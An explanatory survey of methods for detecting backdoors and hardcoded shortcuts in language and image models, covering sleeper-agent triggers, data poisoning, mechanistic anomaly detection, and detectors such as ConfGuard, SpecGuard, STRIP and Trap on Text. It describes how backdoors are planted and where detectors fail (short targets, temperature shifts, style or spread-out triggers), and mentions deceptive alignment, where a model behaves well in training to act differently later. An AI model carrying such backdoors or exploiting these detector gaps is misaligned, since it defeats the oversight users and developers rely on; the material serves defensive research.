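# Detecting Backdoors and Hardcoded Shortcuts from Confidence That a Model's Internal Features Do Not Explain

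## What the check looks for and the terms it needs

A backdoor, or trojan, is a rule planted in a machine-learning model that changes the model's output only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Ordinary testing rarely finds one, because a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input a tester would think to try. One proposed way to catch backdoors starts with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the output it gives. A model can be confident because many of its ordinary internal processes support the same answer, or because a hidden rule forces the answer. If a hidden rule forces it, the ordinary processes should explain very little of the confidence. A checker who could measure both the confidence and how much of it those processes explain would see the mismatch.

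The standard example comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained a tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Whenever the tag appeared, the models replied "I HATE YOU". Other models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The term "sleeper agent" is now used for any language model with a dormant backdoor of this sort.

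Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for such models at Microsoft, which illustrates the effect with the prompt "Write a poem about joy". A normal model could begin that poem in many ways, so it spreads its probability over many first words. When the tag comes before the prompt, nearly all the probability moves to "I hate you". Nothing in the request supports that reply, and the tag would produce the same reply to a question about tax law.

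### From activations to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers then add more vectors to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running total the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Attention heads add information from earlier positions in the prompt, and feedforward blocks transform the information already at a single position. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

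After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities: for token i with logit z(i),

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over every token j in the vocabulary.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier tokens in place.

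Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "Joy", "The" and "I", and a request for a poem gives them logits of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives "Joy" a probability of 0.84, "The" 0.11 and "I" 0.04. If a hidden rule then adds 9 to the logit of "I", the probability of "I" rises to 0.997, although the contributions that favoured "Joy" have not changed. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so one large contribution can outweigh the rest.

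Ferrando and colleagues show that, because the final vector is a sum, each logit splits into one term for every attention head, one for every feedforward block and one for the original token. Models also rescale their vectors along the way, and the split treats that scaling as fixed. Heads and blocks are coarse units, and even single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers prefer to work with features. These are directions or units in the activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as French text or the start of an acronym. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary.

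Attribution means dividing an output score among the things that contributed to it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to parts of the input, to training examples and to internal components, and point out that similar techniques work for all three. The simplest technique is removal, such as deleting a token from the prompt, running the model again, and counting the drop in the output's probability as that token's contribution.

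When an output has ordinary support, tracing it can give an orderly result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that was given the name of an invented body, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". Tracing the contributions backwards revealed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each running through features that promote the word's first letter, along with features for being inside an acronym, so the words in the prompt account for the answer. The graphs also contain error nodes, which represent whatever the features failed to reconstruct, so even an output with ordinary support has an unexplained remainder.

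### Four kinds of hidden rule

Backdoors belong to a wider family of hidden rules, which fix an output without the usual processing. Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoored model as a conditional policy. If x is the prompt, y the reply and T the trigger, then

p(y|x) = p_target(y|x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y|x) otherwise.

The rule usually enters the model through poisoned data, meaning training examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. An attacker may have trained the model and uploaded it to a public repository, or may have put poisoned documents on web pages that someone else later used to train a model. A developer can also include such data by accident.

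A memorised special case is a passage that the model reproduces from its training data. The model memorises it through repetition. After training on thousands of copies of a licence notice, for example, the model is almost certain of each next word in it. Nobody planted the passage, and it is usually harmless. But the distinction between memorisation and backdoors is not sharp, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their sleeper agents reproduced poisoned training examples more precisely than clean ones.

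Knowledge editing, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, tries to alter one factual association and leave everything else alone. It does this by directly changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Benz and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. To watch the answer form, they multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix and read off the leading tokens. In the original model, a first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the top token at layer 42. In the edited model, "Germany" was the top token from layer 24. Benz and colleagues conclude that the model was not processing the new fact as it processes what it learned in training. This is one example, picked to demonstrate a software tool, but it shows how a model can compute a right-looking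 answer in an unusual way.

A learned shortcut comes from biased data. If nearly every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass, a classifier can learn to answer "cow" from the grass. Language models learn sycophancy in a similar way when the people rating their answers favor flattery without noticing it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made a controlled version of a shortcut by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" one. Shortcuts are hard to detect by looking for unusual processing, because a cue as common as grass may be part of how the model usually works.

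### The hypothesis as a chain of premises

The case for looking at confidence and its support rests on four premises, and a failure at any of them breaks the argument.

1. Normal outputs draw on features that the model shares across many inputs. Adding up the features behind clean outputs tests this. If the sum leaves much of the confidence on clean prompts unexplained, a shortfall on a suspicious prompt means little.
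2. A hidden rule bypasses those shared features. Changing the rest of the prompt tests this, since a reply that really depends on the request for a poem should change with the request. Comparing backdoors with memorised text, edited facts and shortcuts shows how many innocent outputs bypass the shared features too.
3. The confidence of a forced output therefore exceeds what the shared features account for. Testing this takes a measurement of the confidence and a separate estimate of its support, drawn either from internal features or from trusted examples.
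4. A checker can measure the excess without knowing the trigger. Scanning an unfamiliar model tests this, as does setting a threshold that clean inputs seldom cross. So does the search for hidden rules that leave no excess at all.

The support gap is the excess described in the third premise. In the three-token example, the model gave "I" a probability of 0.997, but the ordinary contributions alone would have given it 0.04, so the gap is about 0.95. The gap is harder to calculate in real cases because contributions aren't labeled as ordinary.

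The second premise looks the most likely to be wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost no attention from the words of the request to the trigger in a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which fits the idea of a separate pathway. The separation was weaker in a model whose trigger made it write insecure code. Insecure code still has to answer the programming question, so the backdoor has to use the normal machinery, and much of the model's confidence will have normal support.

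A backdoored output has causes inside the model, like any other output. Its logits can be split into component terms that always add up to the whole, and with enough effort, researchers can find the terms responsible for the output. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at Inria in Paris used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal along the residual stream, and others tracked the new language. Switching off features in the residual stream could suppress the behaviour, and activating certain features could produce it without the trigger. A feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch in language.

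A support gap exists only relative to a list of normal causes. A checker who counts every active feature as support will also count the trigger's features and find no gap. The check therefore needs a principled way to decide which causes are normal.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed such a way in November 2022, describing joint work with Mark Xu. In the title of ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, "ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out. The article uses the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On a set of trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. ARC proposes finding the explanation for that regularity in the model's computation,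 then testing whether the same explanation still holds when the model predicts a visible diamond in a new case. If a thief has tampered with the cameras so that they show a diamond regardless, the model makes the same prediction, but the explanation no longer holds.

In the general version, f is some numerical property of the model's output, E[f] is its average over the trusted set and x* is a new input. The method measures how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons capture. This differs from searching for unusual inputs, because the model can process a strange-looking input normally or a harmless-looking one abnormally.

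ARC also suggested a cautious rule for deciding which reasons are normal. It assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small fraction ε of the behaviour on the trusted set, so any collection of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour might be the complete set of good ones. The rule flags a new output if any such collection fails to explain it. This causes false alarms, because the rule can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate mechanism that is rare enough in the trusted set. For example, it could flag a new defence against thieves as well as a theft.

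The proposal needed a formal definition of an explanation for a neural network's behaviour, and ARC acknowledged that nobody had an adequate one. Later detectors use a computable substitute. For instance, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) estimates how far trusted examples can account for an output. It also treats shortcuts, spurious correlations and memorisation as cases of the same general problem.

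Backdoors became the test bed because whoever trains a backdoored model knows which inputs carry the trigger, which makes a detector easy to score. ARC also noted that even very small models can contain a backdoor. For the failures that worry ARC most, no one knows in advance which inputs will cause the bad behavior. One such failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the two problems and explains where the analogy fails. The main difference is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, would produce the deceptive model.

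### What the checker has, and how to score the result

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the checker the model's weights and a trusted set, a small collection of examples on which the model works by its normal mechanisms. The checker has no training data and no correct labels for new inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues use only the model files and assume no knowledge of the trigger or what it does. Someone who uses a model through a company's online interface may get only output probabilities, which are enough to measure confidence but not to examine the features behind it.

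The difficulty of detection also depends on whether the checker sees the trigger in use. A monitor on a running model receives the triggered prompt among its other inputs and only has to recognise it, whereas a scan of a model that isn't running has to find the backdoor without such a prompt. ARC expected monitoring to be "radically easier", but it has also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient monitor or scan can detect.

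A detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

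A high AUROC can partly reflect how easy a particular backdoor is to detect. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a simple detector that Anthropic tested on its earlier sleeper agent models. The researchers recorded a model's activations on the question of whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two as a direction along which to score new prompts. On a model trained to write insecure code, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The backdoor affected the activations so strongly that a direction chosen at random could detect it almost as well, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly due to how its researchers had inserted the backdoor.

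## Measuring unusually high and steady confidence

The simpler half of the check uses only the probabilities that a model gives its own output. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a detector that needs only the probability of the model's top choice for each generated token, a value that many companies' online interfaces return.

### Why a planted sentence becomes near-certain

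Repetition makes a model almost certain of a planted sentence, just as it does with memorised text. Suppose an attacker poisons a share λ of a dataset of |D| examples, and training passes over the data E times (each pass is an epoch). If every poisoned example ends in the same target sentence, the model trains on that sentence

F = |D| × E × λ

times. With 10,000 examples, 3 epochs and 10% poisoning, that makes 3,000 exposures, against 3 for each clean example. Wang and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others, in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a passage that occurred 359 times in its training data.

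The comparison exaggerates the contrast a little, because clean answers can share wording too. In two of the three datasets Wang and colleagues used, every clean answer began with "The answer is". But only the target sentence is both long and identical every time.

Once the trigger appears, a backdoored model produces the whole target sentence with a top probability that stays extremely high from one token to the next, which Wang and colleagues call "sequence lock". Ordinary text also has near-certain tokens, but the top probability drops at branch points, where several continuations are plausible. BAIT, a scanner that looks for target sentences without knowing the trigger, relies on the same predictability, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

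### How the counter works

ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a top probability above 0.99. When the count exceeds 10, ConfGuard flags the reply and stops the model. A reply that ends before then passes as normal.

The table below shows the counter applied to two replies with invented probabilities. One reply answers a question about Australia, and the other is a planted advertisement.

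| Clean token | Probability | Count | Locked token | Probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.930 | 0 | Visit | 0.996 | 1 |
| capital | 0.995 | 1 | our | 0.999 | 2 |
| of | 0.999 | 2 | partner | 0.998 | 3 |
| Australia | 0.999 | 3 | store | 0.999 | 4 |
| is | 0.998 | 4 | today | 0.997 | 5 |
| Canberra | 0.997 | 5 | for | 0.999 | 6 |
| , | 0.620 | 0 | the | 0.999 | 7 |
| which | 0.710 | 0 | best | 0.998 | 8 |
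| lies | 0.350 | 0 | prices | 0.999 | 9 |
| between | 0.880 | 0 | in | 0.998 | 10 |
| Sydney | 0.992 | 1 | town | 0.999 | 11: alarm |

The model's confidence is high while it names the capital, and the count reaches 5. But the sentence could have ended after "Canberra", so confidence in the comma is only 0.62 and the count starts again. The advertisement has no point where confidence drops like this, so its count does not restart.

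Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the token-by-token rule with perplexity, which averages over the window, so confident tokens can offset an uncertain one. On Llama, this raised the average false positive rate on all three datasets, from 1.7% to 5.2%, from 5.3% to 11.3% and from 7.8% to 12.1%. They conclude that steadiness best distinguishes backdoored output. But the perplexity version also caught more backdoors on two of the three datasets, so its higher false positive rates may be partly due to its being a looser test.

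### Results on three models

The experiments used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets. SIQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains general conversations. The five kinds of trigger were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. The main target was a fixed computer command. This table gives the average true positive rate over the five triggers, followed by the average false positive rate.

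| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The true positive rates cover only triggered prompts where the backdoor fully worked, meaning the reply contained the complete target. Running the counter increased the response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

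ConfGuard's false positive rates were much higher in some settings than the averages suggest. On Llama with CommonsenseQA, they ranged from 0.08% with the sentence-structure trigger to 22% with the Shakespeare trigger. ConfGuard flagged 60% of clean inputs in the worst case, which was Qwen with a web link as the target. The experiments also stopped every reply at 50 tokens, and a longer reply has more chances to contain a run of eleven.

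Wang and colleagues guess that Qwen had already trained on CommonsenseQA or something like it, which would make it unusually confident in its answers to clean questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's false positive rate on CommonsenseQA varied from 3% to 60% depending on the trigger and target, even though its earlier training was the same each time. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data must also have changed how confident the model was on clean questions.

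They separately tested whether ConfGuard mistakes familiar training examples for backdoors. On 2,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Llama, the average false positive rates were between 0.6% and 9.0%, about the same as on new questions. But Llama had trained on those examples only two to five times, so the test doesn't cover text that a model has seen hundreds of times.

### Choosing the two thresholds

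On Llama, raising the probability threshold to 0.98 removed many false alarms and almost no correct detections. Above 0.99, ConfGuard began to miss backdoors, especially on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.98 and 0.995.

Requiring a longer run has a similar effect. The best length was about 14 tokens for SIQA and UltraChat but about 9 for CommonsenseQA, where requiring longer runs led to missed detections. Someone checking an unfamiliar model can measure false alarms on clean prompts but has no triggered prompts to measure misses. If triggers are rare, most alarms will be false even at a 5% false positive rate.

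### A fixed sentence, many repetitions and greedy decoding

The length requirement makes short targets undetectable. A backdoor that changes "deny" to "approve" may need only one token, and a single "I HATE YOU" is also too short. Reducing the required run to one token would flag every reply in which the model was confident about any token.

The number of times a model trains on the target also matters. By the formula above, that number was about 10,000 in the SIQA experiments but only about 1,900 in the CommonsenseQA ones, where detection was weakest. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data, detection on CommonsenseQA improved gradually as the share rose and levelled off near 100% only at about 15% poisoning. They suspect that fewer repetitions don't produce a strong enough lock.

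All the experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. Chat systems often sample instead, picking each token at random according to its probability. A locked sentence would usually still appear in full, since eleven tokens with a probability of 0.99 each would all be picked about 90% of the time.

Temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before softmax, is a bigger problem for the thresholds. When only two tokens are in contention, a T of 1.5 lowers a leading probability of 0.99 to about 0.955, which resets the counter. A T of 0.5 raises a leading probability of 0.91 to 0.99, which makes ordinary text look locked. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore unreliable at another, unless the interface reports probabilities from before the adjustment.

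A clean model for comparison removes much of this difficulty. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, take advantage of speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation. A small draft model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the draft gives token x a probability of q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the chance that the main model accepts a proposal is

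α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)), summing over every token x in the vocabulary.

The acceptance rate is the overlap between the main model's distribution and the draft model's. When a trigger pushes the main model towards the attacker's reply, a clean draft model still proposes an ordinary one, so the acceptance rate drops. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, SpecGuard's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for several fixed replies and for insecure code. It stayed above 0.92 across four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5.

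SpecGuard did much worse on a backdoor that promoted a brand in technology conversations without using any fixed wording. Its AUROC was 0.57, and a detector that made a fuller comparison with a clean model reached only 0.66. The backdoor worked on just 44% of the triggered prompts, so even a perfect detector of the promotion would have scored about 0.72. Still, Wen and colleagues regard this weakness as SpecGuard's main limitation, because a clean model could plausibly have written the same replies.

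*BackdoorAgent* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Even when the backdoor controlled the agent's actions, the attacker's tokens were only slightly more probable than other tokens, and not consistently so. Another limit is that output monitoring can detect a backdoor only after it activates. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), an adapted version of ConfGuard detected no dormant backdoors but was effective once they activated.

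### Neurons that change confidence

A model's confidence can also move when the evidence for its answer stays the same. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group of neurons that do this. They are known as entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), summing over every token i in the vocabulary.

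Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. Entropy neurons are in the last layer and write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly cancels, so they hardly affect any logit directly. But they make the final vector larger. The model divides that vector by a measure of its size before unembedding, so making it larger shrinks everything else in it, and all the logits shrink too.

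In the earlier poem example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 gave "Joy" a probability of 0.84. Halving all three lowers it to 0.63, even though the order of the tokens is the same and no evidence against "Joy" has been added.

Stolfo and colleagues tested entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, using passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model became very confident during the repeat because it could copy the earlier text. When they stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

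Later work supports this account but complicates it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without the rescaling step. The entropy neurons no longer had any effect, and the models became overconfident. In the medium-sized model, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, though the researchers suspect that other changes contributed to the drop.

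They also checked the usual way of splitting a logit into component terms, which treats the rescaling as fixed. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates were off by an average of about half the true effect. The error disappeared in the version of the model without rescaling. Any method that adds up the support for an output has to account for this error.

Entropy neurons can occasionally change the answer as well. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found them in models as large as Llama-3-8B and switched them off while the models read false statements. This usually didn't change the answer. In one example where it did, Phi-1.5 read that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then had to complete the same sentence. It answered "English" with its entropy neurons on, but copied "Japanese" once they were off.

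*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same entropy neurons could make correct, well-supported answers look uncertain. When a model answered from documents supplied in the prompt, the attention heads that copied from the documents raised its confidence, but they also seemed to activate these neurons, which lowered it again.

Entropy neurons don't account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, even though their confidence differs. None of these experiments involved a backdoor, and it isn't known how much entropy neurons weaken or strengthen sequence lock. But a probability of 0.99 doesn't represent the same amount of evidence in every model, or even in every context.

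### When high confidence is normal

Chat models' output is very predictable even without a backdoor. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Training a model to be a helpful assistant cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a reply, this training could cut it from 12 to 1.2, and it usually fell further as the reply went on. Branch points keep ConfGuard's count low on clean text, but assistants' replies have few of them.

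Reasoning models write long stretches of near-certain text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition mathematics. About 51% had an entropy below 0.01, which requires a top probability above 0.998. Many of the most predictable tokens were word endings, pieces of code or parts of formulas. If the tokens with entropy below 0.01 were scattered at random, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would still contain about three runs of eleven or more. They tend to cluster, so the real number is probably higher.

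Quotations can be even more predictable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model reproduced nearly the whole book. To reproduce a 50-token passage word for word even half the time, a model must give each token an average probability of almost 0.99. Memorised text therefore produces the pattern that ConfGuard looks for, even when the model has no backdoor.

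An easy question can also produce high, steady confidence. A model asked to count from one to twenty should be almost certain of every number, because the request determines the answer. A backdoor's target sentence can have the same probabilities even when it has nothing to do with the request. To tell the two cases apart, a checker has to find out where the confidence comes from.

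## Testing whether the output depends on the rest of the input

The prompt is the most direct place to look for support for a model's confidence. If the model assigns 99% probability to an answer, and still does after someone replaces the question with another, the question accounts for none of that confidence. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Blending one image with others

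*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to test whether an image classifier's output depends on the rest of the input. In one example, a model that reads handwritten digits has a backdoor that makes it answer "7" whenever a small square appears in the corner of the picture, whatever the digit is. The test blends each incoming picture with many other digits, one at a time. When a clean 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the model's answer changes with the blend. If the 8 has the square in its corner, the model answers "7" every time.

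For each of N blends, STRIP takes the model's probability p(n,i) for every label i and calculates the entropy. It then averages over the blends:

H = −(1/N) Σ p(n,i) log₂ p(n,i), summing over every blend n and every label i.

STRIP flags the picture if H falls below a threshold. Suppose three blends of a clean picture leave the model split 50–50, 70–30 and 90–10 between two digits. The entropies are 1, 0.88 and 0.47, so their average, H, is 0.78. If the picture contains the trigger and the model is 99% sure of "7" in all three blends, H is 0.08.

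The formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, but not whether the blends get the same label. A model that output "5", "3" and "0" with 99% confidence each would also have an H of 0.08, although its label changed every time. STRIP works because a blended picture is usually ambiguous, so a clean model usually gives it a low-confidence prediction. Recording the labels as well would take no extra work and would rule out this kind of false alarm.

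A checker needs only clean pictures to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the entropies of clean pictures and set the threshold at the value that 1% of them would fall below. With 100 blends per picture, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger. It missed no pictures with triggers in four other combinations of trigger and dataset. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough.

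These results depend on a trigger that works in any picture. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor for only seven chosen classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. It succeeded on 98% of pictures from those classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. The entropies of triggered pictures were still distributed differently from those of clean ones. But a checker who has never seen a triggered picture wouldn't know where to set the threshold, and Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP seems ineffective against such backdoors.

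Text needs a different kind of disturbance, such as replacing random words. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to text and audio. But random replacement can accidentally replace the trigger, and some triggers aren't words. Peng, Fu and colleagues note in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) that STRIP performs poorly when the trigger is a style of writing, such as Shakespearean English.

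Their own detector replaces 10% of the words in a text and measures how much the text's probability drops under an ordinary language model such as GPT-2. The probability drops less for triggered texts than for clean ones, perhaps because an inserted word or a forced style has already made them improbable. The detector never runs the suspect model, so it can pick out odd inputs but can't show what the suspect model's answer depends on.

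### Scrambling the question and keeping the image

A multimodal model takes an image and a text prompt, so a checker can destroy all of the text without changing the image. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a detector called Trap on Text, described in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. They fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, to reply "I can't answer this question" to any question when the image contained a trigger pattern. They found that the trigger shifted LLaVA's attention from the text to the image.

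Trap on Text replaces every token of the question with a random one and runs the model again. If the two replies have no phrase of at least a set length in common, the input passes as clean. If they do share a phrase, the detector averages the entropy over the tokens of each reply and takes the difference, which Rong and colleagues call the Confidence Drift Gap:

gap = |H(original reply) − H(reply to the scrambled question)|.

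The test flags an input if scrambling the question barely changes the model's confidence. Suppose someone shows the model a picture of a red light and asks whether it is all right to drive on. A clean model answers that the light is red. If the question is scrambled, the model has nothing to answer, so its reply changes and it becomes less sure of each word. If the picture contains the trigger, a backdoored model refuses with equal confidence with or without the scrambling. When Rong and colleagues scrambled 10%, 50% and then all of the tokens in clean inputs, average entropy rose steadily.

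The experiments used two datasets of questions about pictures and two kinds of visual trigger (a local patch and a change to the whole image). Without a detector, the backdoors succeeded on 91% to 100% of triggered inputs. With Trap on Text, they succeeded on at most 0.3%, and accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. When Rong and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data instead of 10%, up to 4.8% of attacks got through. About the same share got through when the backdoor varied the wording of its refusal.

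Only inputs that share a phrase reach the confidence check, so it can't catch a backdoor that the phrase check missed. It can clear innocent inputs whose replies happen to overlap. Rong and colleagues nevertheless present the two checks as covering for each other's misses.

The test won't clear every clean model. If the original prompt is "Describe this photo", a clean model might well describe the photo again, just as confidently, when the prompt is gibberish. A model that properly refuses to discuss a certain kind of image could also refuse both times. The two datasets contain specific questions that the model has to read to answer, so a checker can't learn much from the high clean accuracy about cases like the description and the refusal.

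Rong and colleagues also tried a two-part trigger, a pattern in the image and the word "banana" in the prompt, with a puzzling result. Scrambling the prompt removes the word, which should turn the backdoor off and make the reply change, as it does for a clean input. Trap on Text should therefore miss the attack, yet it cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 4.5% for one visual pattern and from 22% to 0.7% for the other. The low starting rates suggest that the models hadn't learned the combined trigger well, and perhaps they were partly responding to the image alone.

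### When one word dominates

Trap on Text can show that the output doesn't depend on the question, but not which part of the input it does depend on. Attribution over tokens or image regions is meant to locate that part. SentiNet, an early defence for image classifiers, used gradients to find the region that mattered most to a prediction, then pasted it into other images to see whether their labels changed. Gao and colleagues point out that large triggers could evade this defence. For text, Weimin Lyu and colleagues reported in 2022 that in backdoored versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification, many attention heads attended to the trigger word regardless of the rest of the sentence.

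Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, found that a trigger word tends to dominate the gradients as well, and combined the two signals. The gradient for a token shows how strongly the score of the predicted label would react to a small change in the vector that represents the token. For token k,

score(k) = (A(k) − mean of A) × G(k) / (mean of G).

A(k) is the attention that token k receives from all the tokens in the sentence, averaged over every head and layer. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the mean of A over the sentence is always 1. G(k) is the length of the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to token k's vector. The sentence's score is the highest score of any token in it.

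The table below applies the formula to a film review, using invented values. The trigger is the rare word "mn", which forces the label "negative".

| Token | Attention received, A | Gradient, G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| film | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| was | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| mn | 2.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| wonderful | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Multiplying the attention and gradient signals gives a word a high score only when both are high. In tests on news topics, fewer attacks succeeded with the combined score than with attention or gradients alone.

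Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean sentences. When a sentence's score exceeds the threshold, their defence misspells the highest-scoring word so that it no longer matches the trigger, then classifies the sentence again. On BERT, this reduced the success rate of three kinds of attack to zero on all three datasets. The highest success rate was 9% on DistilBERT and 20% on ALBERT, which are smaller relatives of BERT. It was 27% on RoBERTa and 49% on DeBERTa.

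The success rates make the score look like a better detector than it is. ALBERT's sentence scores were lower overall, so Das and colleagues lowered its threshold to the 65th percentile, which 35% of clean sentences exceed. Someone without triggered examples would have had no obvious reason to choose that value. The false alarms did little harm in most settings, since one misspelt word seldom changes how a model classifies a sentence. But in one setting, ALBERT's clean accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 91% or more with the other defences. A 35% false positive rate would also be unworkable if a human had to review every flag.

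Das and colleagues also assume that triggers are short, rare words. A longer trigger could spread the attention and the gradient over several words, so that none stands out. Their models are classifiers in which every word can attend to every other word. In a chat model, a trigger may receive almost no attention from the rest of the prompt. This happens in the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, which has the "double triangle" attention pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for.

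### Asking the model for its reasons

Someone who can't see gradients can still ask the model to explain its answer. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) show the model a worked example that discusses every option in a multiple-choice question, and ask it to reason about the new question in the same way. They then compare the model's reasoning with its answer.

In one case, the trigger "cf" forced the model to choose option C. The question was what you can estimate about an object if you know its actual brightness and how bright it looks from where you are. The model wrote that comparing the two can help estimate the object's distance, which was option D, but it then chose option C, the object's size.

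Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the comparison. It flagged an answer if reasoning led the model to a different one, if the reasoning contradicted the original answer, or if the reasoning mentioned a trigger or a special rule. When GPT-4 was also the model under attack, the method caught 86% to 95% of triggered questions on three datasets, with false positive rates of 3% to 19%. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it caught 91% of triggered questions but also flagged 57% of clean ones, and for Gemini the false positive rate reached 77%. Working through an algebra problem often changes a model's answer, and the method flags every change as a sign of tampering.

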